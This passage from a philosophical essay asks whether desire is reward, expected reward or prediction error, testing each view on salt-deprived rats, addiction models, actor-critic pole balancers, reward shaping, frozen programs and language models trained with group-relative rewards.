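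Treating "lever while short of salt" as a new state would not help either. The rats had never been in that state, so its value would start at 0, and they would have had no reason to rush to the lever.

Berridge's account adds the animal's current condition. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces the idea to two psychologists. In the 1970s Dalbir Bindra proposed that cues take on some of the motivating power of the rewards they predict, and in the 1980s Frederick Toates added that this power depends on bodily state, much as food is more rewarding to someone who is hungry. In the version Robinson and Berridge use, a cue's power to attract is

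Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

where r is what the animal has learned about the outcome and κ (kappa) represents the current state of its body and brain. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the learned value stands. If salt loss raises κ to about 7.4, log κ is 2, and a learned value of −1 becomes an attraction of 1. Multiplying by κ wouldn't work, because a positive multiple of −1 is still negative. And κ has to apply specifically to salt, since the rats' interest in sugar didn't increase.

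The lever must therefore have reminded the rats of the salty *taste*, not just of something bad. If they had stored only the number −1, they could not have told that the salt lever, rather than some other unpleasant cue, had become attractive.

Other models get the same result while staying closer to reward learning. *Reward Bases* (2024) proposes a learner that keeps separate values for different kinds of reward and combines them according to its current needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) adds a measure of how far the body is from its healthy state. Suppose reward, r, is the reduction in that distance, the healthy salt level is 10, and a mouthful adds 2. Then r is −2 for a rat at 10, because the mouthful moves it 2 units away from the healthy level, and 2 for a rat at 6, because the mouthful moves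 it 2 units closer.

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports direct evidence that salt loss reverses the dopamine response to salt. The taste of salt normally pushed the firing of rats' dopamine neurons below its usual level, but after salt loss it produced bursts larger than those for sugar.

### Is wanting a kind of expectation?

The table below compares the salt experiment with two accounts of addiction. For the sensitised addict, it assumes that the drug's reward is 1, that the addict has learned this correctly, and that drug use has raised log κ to 2.

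| Learner | Reward on getting it | Stored value of the cue | Attraction of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat with normal salt levels | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Salt-deprived rat, first sight of the lever | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Addict in Redish's model, after 100 uses | 1 | 10.75 | 10.75 |
| Addict after incentive sensitisation | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The reward view handles the salt-deprived rat well, since salt would now reward the rat and so the rat wants it, even though it has never enjoyed any. The defender must still explain how the desire arose overnight. One option is that the link from salt to reward varies with the body's needs. Schroeder's own answer is that the rat always wanted a healthy salt level and that salt is only a means to it, which is as hard to believe of the rat as it was of the hungry child. Either way, the link must be able to act on a remembered taste, because the rats approached the lever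 before they got any salt. That weakens Pober's argument that received reward comes too late to motivate anyone.

The reward view implies that most of an addict's motivation isn't desire. Arpaly and Schroeder accept this, but anyone who thinks addicts badly want their drugs will count it against the view.

The expected-reward view agrees with common sense about Redish's addict. Pober describes the reward system as keeping recorded values for kinds of objects it has encountered, and the rats' recorded value for salt was bad. To give the right verdict about the rats, he must therefore allow the system to work out a new expectation on the spot. This would change his account of the system more than his definition of desire.

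Neither case supports the prediction-error view. If a rat revalues the lever, the lever's appearance will produce a positive error, but only because the rat has already worked out that salt is worth having. And in Redish's model, the error that occurs when the drug is received shrinks as the addiction gets worse.

The sensitised addict is the hardest case for all three views, because the cue's attraction exceeds both the reward and the learned expectation. The salt experiment can't settle whether such cases exist. Robinson and Berridge's deprived rats did like the salt when they tasted it, so a rat that correctly expected to enjoy it would have behaved the same way. To separate wanting from expectation, experimenters would need an animal that is drawn to something it correctly predicts won't be rewarding. Robinson and Berridge suggest that addicts could be like this, wanting drugs they know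 will be unpleasant.

They also mention earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats had to taste salt again before they would perform actions that had previously produced it. So a deprived rat may be drawn to a cue for salt but not work to get any. As with the rats that worked harder for cocaine but chose saccharin, it is unclear which behaviour shows what the animal wants, or whether a single state causes both.

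## Which signal would be the desire in an artificial learner

It is hard to tell whether reward, value or prediction error drives a rat towards a lever, because nobody can read these quantities directly from its brain. In a computer program that learns from reward, all three are numbers that a programmer can print out. If desires are states of a reward-learning system, whatever the system is made of, some programs should have desires, and we should be able to check which number those desires depend on.

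Tan argues that such programs do have desires. The example is a standard exercise from the 1980s, in which a program must balance a pole hinged to a cart only by pushing the cart one way or the other along a track. In Tan's version of the actor-critic learner, the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each push, and the actor favours the push with the higher estimate. Tan uses the simpler formula for the error, δ = r − V.

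On Schroeder's definition, a program that desires something must be able to represent it. So Tan first argues that the program has representations, using Shea's 2018 theory of content. On this theory, internal states have content if they help a system perform a task in a way that meets three conditions.

1. The system achieves its result in varied circumstances. A trained program rights the pole whichever way it tips, whereas a program that always pushed right would succeed only if the hinge stopped the pole from tipping left.
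2. Some process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, explains why the system keeps achieving the result. A ball that bounces around a box until it happens to fall through a hole doesn't meet this condition.
3. The system's internal states correlate with things that matter to the task, and the system makes use of the correlation.

Tan thinks the pole balancer meets all three conditions, and gives each number a content. V represents the average payoff of a push. The error, δ, represents how far V was from the reward received and directs the critic to correct V, as on Shea's account of error signals. And r represents reward, because it enters the error with a positive sign, so the program comes to repeat the pushes that bring more r. If the formula were V − r, the program would come to repeat the pushes that had turned out worse than it predicted.

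The point about the sign is a good reason to say that r works as a reward rather than a punishment, but it doesn't identify what the program desires. The number 1 doesn't represent a pole. For the program to desire an upright pole, a representation of the upright pole would have to produce r, and Tan doesn't show that it does.

Tan also gives two accounts of what constituting something as a reward means. On the first, it means creating a learning signal, which is δ in this program. On the second, it means tending to *contribute* to a learning signal, as r does. The two accounts lead to different answers once the program is good at its task.

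A pole balancer built like Barto's learner illustrates the difference. Its critic estimates the values of states, and its actor chooses pushes using separate tendencies, which δ corrects. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 on every step, including the one on which the pole falls, and γ is 0.99. If it can balance the pole forever, the value of an upright pole is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on, or 100. Using the full formula, the error on each step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100, or 0. If someone then knocks the pole over and ends the task, the error is 1 + 0 − 100, or −99. In Tan's own version, V would settle at 1, so the error while balancing would also be 0.

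A program that balances the pole perfectly gets a reward on every step but produces a learning signal only when something goes wrong. If the upright pole were a reward because it created that signal, the program would stop treating it as one just when it had mastered the task. Tan therefore needs the account on which contributing to the signal is enough to make something a reward, and that account makes the reward r the basis of the desire.

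### Two programs with the same errors

We can change a program's rewards without changing any of its prediction errors. The method comes from reward shaping, where badly chosen bonuses can distract a learner from its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. They give every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. They proved that this never changes which ways of acting are best. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is also safe, but no other kind of change is guaranteed to be unless we know more about the task.

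Suppose we add such a bonus and also subtract Φ from the critic's estimates. The error is then:

δ = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

Every Φ cancels, leaving r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the original error.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a matching result about whole histories of learning. A learner that gets the bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one that doesn't, if the second learner's initial estimates are higher by Φ and both have the same experiences. Wiewiora's learners estimate the values of actions, and nearly all the usual rules for choosing between actions depend only on the differences between those estimates. Adding Φ to the estimate for every action in a state doesn't change the differences, so under those rules the two learners are also equally likely to choose each action next.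 This is easier to see in a program built like Barto's learner, because the actor receives only δ.

Neither paper discusses desire, but their mathematics is useful for testing theories of desire. Carrot is the pole balancer that gets a reward of 1 on every step. Another program, Stick, gets the same reward plus a bonus, with Φ set to 100 while the pole is up and 0 once it has fallen. The bonus for keeping the pole up is 0.99 × 100 − 100, or −1, which cancels the reward of 1. The bonus for a fall is 0 − 100, which turns the reward of 1 into −99.

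| | Carrot | Stick |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a step with the pole up | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for a fall | 1 | −99 |
| Value of an upright pole before training | 0 | −100 |
| Error on the first step with the pole up | 1 | 1 |
| Value of an upright pole after training | 100 | 0 |
| Error while balancing after training | 0 | 0 |
| Error for a fall after training | −99 | −99 |

Given the same random numbers, Carrot and Stick will push the cart the same way at every step during and after training. On the prediction-error view, they have the same desires. On the reward view, Carrot wants the pole to stay up, while Stick has no such desire and is only averse to its falling. The expected-reward view also distinguishes them, because after training, Carrot predicts a reward of 100 from an upright pole and Stick predicts 0.

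We do draw this distinction between people. One gardener weeds because she loves her roses, and another weeds just as often because he dreads what the neighbours will say. But we'd expect the two gardeners to feel differently while they work. If pleasure is the prediction error, as Schroeder thinks, Carrot and Stick would feel exactly alike, supposing they could feel anything. They also act and learn alike. Schroeder placed desires in the reward system because desires were supposed to explain action and pleasure, but the difference in reward between Carrot and Stick affects neither. This supports the prediction-error view better than any of the evidence from animals.

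A reward theorist can reply that the difference shows up if we interfere with the programs. Suppose we set both programs' rewards to 0 after training and then knock the poles over. Carrot's error is 0 + 0 − 100, so its actor is still strongly corrected for falling until its estimates fade. Stick's error is 0 + 0 − 0, so its actor is no longer corrected. The programs therefore work differently, even though the difference doesn't show in normal operation.

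Another reply treats preferences as basic. For Carrot, balancing forever is worth 100 and falling now is worth 1. For Stick, they are worth 0 and −99. Both programs prefer balancing to falling by 99, and they differ only in where zero is. This reply doesn't need δ and matches the programs' behaviour, but it gives up the idea that reward alone separates desire from aversion. Arpaly and Schroeder could still separate them in animals, if brains have distinct systems for reward and punishment, but not in a program that uses a single number for both.

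Shaping also bears on the argument from cues. In the juice example, with γ at 1, let Φ be 1 from the tone until the juice is due and 0 otherwise. The reward is then 1 at the tone and 0 at the juice, but with suitably lowered estimates the errors on every trial are the same as before. So we can't tell from the errors whether the tone or the juice supplies the reward. If the tone sounds and no juice comes, though, the shaped learner gets a reward of −1 when the juice is due. Its rewards therefore add up to 1 on trials with juice and 0 on trials without, as the original learner's do. A theorist who counts net contributions over a whole trial will conclude that both learners want juice, whereas one who looks only at r at each moment will reach different conclusions about them.

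### Whose reward is it?

The reward view also assumes that r, or the link that produces it, belongs to the learner. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a program sends an action to its environment and gets back a reward and the next state. When a program called DQN learned to play Atari games, for example, its reward was the game score. Carrot likewise receives its reward as a number from the code that simulates the cart, whereas an animal has to work out for itself what a drop of juice is worth.

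Perhaps we should count the scoring code as part of the learner, which has no skull to mark where it ends. Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions* that theorists can move the boundary between an animal and its environment so that even the animal's hunger counts as part of the environment. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, depends on a frame of reference. If desire also depends on a frame of reference, Carrot might have a desire relative to one boundary but not relative to another.

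Moving the boundary doesn't fully solve the problem, because Schroeder's definition requires a *representation* of P to contribute to the learning signal. If Juan mistakes a grimace for a smile, his brain will still treat it as a reward. Carrot's scoring code checks the simulated pole, not Carrot's representation of it. If a fault made every pole look upright to Carrot, its reward would still depend on the pole's actual position. So by a strict reading of the definition, Carrot doesn't desire an upright pole even if the scoring code is part of it. An engineer could change that by having Carrot compute its reward from its own input. Carrot could then be rewarded by mistake, as animals can, which is a real difference even if it may seem odd for a desire to depend on such a small change.

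Gershman describes a learner that chooses its own rewards. It picks a goal, such as reaching the end of a maze, and gives itself a reward of 1 for getting there. To choose a goal, it scores each candidate by the total prediction error it expects from pursuing it. The intermediate terms cancel when the errors are added, so this total equals the true value of pursuing the goal minus the learner's current estimate of that value. If the true value is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.3, the goal scores 0.5. Once the learner knows the way, the estimate is also 0.8 and the goal scores 0, so the learner moves on to another goal.

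If any learner wants prediction errors, this one does. But it wants them because they have replaced rewards in the formula it uses to choose goals, so a reward theorist can accept the case. The learner is also a poor model of Nora, because if she worked this way, she would give up tea as soon as she could predict it. Gershman allows that agents may still prefer higher values after they have nothing left to learn, so he proposes a mixture of value and expected error. With equal weights, the mastered goal would score 0.4 instead of 0, and all of that score would come from value.

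### After the training stops

Engineers often train a program until it is good enough and then switch off its learning. With its learning off, Carrot still keeps the pole up, but it no longer needs r, δ or its critic, since the actor can choose pushes on its own. If an engineer deletes everything but the actor, none of the three candidates for desire is left in the program.

Butlin thinks a frozen program like this can still be an agent. He starts from Dretske's idea that learning must connect an internal state to a behaviour, but objects that this alone would make an agent of AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs. AlexNet's labels don't affect which photograph it gets next, whereas a pole balancer's pushes affect what happens next, and it learns to make them partly because of the later rewards they make possible. For Butlin, an output is an action if it results from learning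 that is sensitive to whether outputs make later rewards possible, and the outputs of a program frozen after such learning still result from it.

Butlin accepts that history matters to agency even when behaviour doesn't differ. Suppose an engineer trains a new program to copy Carrot's pushes by showing it the correct push for each position of the pole. On Butlin's account, the copy isn't an agent, because its training only compared single pushes with the right answers. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that programs that use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons.

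Butlin writes about agency and goals, but a reward theorist could use his idea to say that a frozen program desires an upright pole if past rewards for upright poles explain its present pushes. This is close to Dretske's original theory, so it faces Ludwig's objection about the man who has existed for only five minutes. Butlin accepts the parallel consequence for agency, that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. It is harder to accept that such a replica wouldn't want a drink if it had a dry throat and a glass of water in front of it.

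The reward theorist could instead compare the frozen program to Nora asleep, whose link from tea to reward still exists. This comparison works if the program's learning is only switched off, but not if an engineer has deleted the training code, because then there is no link to reactivate. Whether the program wants anything would then depend on whether its owner had kept the training code. The dispositional version of the prediction-error view has the same problem, since a program without that code has no disposition to produce prediction errors.

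The expected-reward view does better with some frozen programs. DQN chooses actions by comparing its estimates of their values, so it must keep those estimates to play. Butlin's 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. During play, with no reward signal or learning, one of its networks evaluates possible future positions, and these evaluations make AlphaGo more likely to choose moves that lead to good ones.

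Butlin asks what a program would need to have experiences that feel good or bad, and he concludes that there's no reason to think it must keep training. He suggests that DQN's action values resemble feelings of motivation more than pleasure or displeasure, because they come at the end of the evaluation and don't feed into further thinking. That would count against DQN's having pleasures, but we'd expect it of a desire. On Pober's theory, then, a frozen DQN could still want a high score, while a frozen Carrot reduced to its actor could not want anything.

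### Language models and the missing critic

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Butlin argues that this doesn't make it an agent, because its predictions during this training don't affect the text it gets next. Developers then often train the model further with rewards, for example by giving it a 1 for each correct answer to a mathematics problem and a 0 for each wrong one. The model's own reasoning becomes part of the text it continues from, and the reward depends on the answer that reasoning reaches. A model trained this way seems to meet Butlin's conditions for agency.

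Some methods for this training don't use a critic. In group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same question several times. The training program scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 6 of 8 answers are right, so the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right answer then scores (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about +0.58, and a wrong one scores about −1.73. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

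These scores resemble prediction errors, but nothing has made a prediction, because the average summarises what the model has just done rather than an estimate it held beforehand. So the training program contains no signal that would be desire on the expected-reward view, and only a substitute for δ on the prediction-error view. The substitute also has the familiar problem with success. A right answer scores about +2.65 if it is the only one of 8, but 0 if all 8 are right, so on the prediction-error view the model would have no desire to answer correctly the questions it always gets right.

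The reward view avoids this result, since a right answer earns 1 regardless of how the others turn out. But group scoring also removes information about the size of the reward. If right answers earned 0 and wrong ones −1, the scores would be the same, as in Carrot and Stick. They would also be the same if right answers earned 10 and wrong ones 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. On the reward view, the model in that last case should want right answers ten times as much, but its training would be identical, so it is hard to believe that its desire would be stronger. A reward theorist could say that the strength of a desire depends on reward *after* scaling, but then that strength would vary with how often the model succeeds.

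A model trained without a critic might still develop estimates of value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for such estimates in several trained models. They trained a small separate network to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether the model would answer correctly. They then restricted the network to less than 1% of the model's neurons, which they call value neurons, and its predictions were nearly as accurate. Some of the predictive information was present before the model began its answer.

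Xu and colleagues then silenced the top 1% of these neurons in one layer at a time. Across the four layers they tried, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%. Recall of facts, which they tested in one layer, barely changed.

They also found a small set of neurons, which they call dopamine neurons, that tracked prediction error. They measured this error by stopping the model after each paragraph and having it finish the answer many times, which showed how much that paragraph had raised or lowered the model's chance of success. In their examples, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

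These neurons carry something like V and δ, but that is weak evidence of desire. A bookmaker can estimate a horse's chances without caring whether it wins. On Pober's theory, the value neurons would be desires only if the model used them to pursue right answers. Silencing them shows that the model's reasoning depends on them in some way, but not that it uses them for this purpose. Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary, partly because the neurons they silenced may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons. Although dopamine causes learning in animals, nothing in the study suggests that the model's dopamine neurons change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

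Other recent work attributes desires to AI systems without appealing to reward. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines desires as representations of target states, or as rankings of such states, and finds good reasons to ascribe them to many AI systems. It also acknowledges that language models can give inconsistent answers to different users, so whether they have stable states of this kind is partly an empirical question. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are programs that use a language model to form plans and act on them. It concludes that, on a wide range of theories, such agents can have beliefs and desires, though someone who thinks desires require an internal organisation like ours may disagree.

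Suppose a user asks a language agent to book a flight to Lisbon, and the agent writes down that goal and works towards it for an hour. It represents a target state, so by the definition in *Can AI systems have free will?* it may well want to book the flight. But its training probably never rewarded it for booking flights to Lisbon. A reward theorist could say that, through training, doing what users ask became a reward for the agent, and that the desire to book the flight is what Arpaly and Schroeder call a realizer desire, since booking it would be an instance of doing what a user asked. If the agent's model had learned only to predict text, the reward theorist couldn't say this, and would have to say that the agent spent an hour pursuing something it didn't want.
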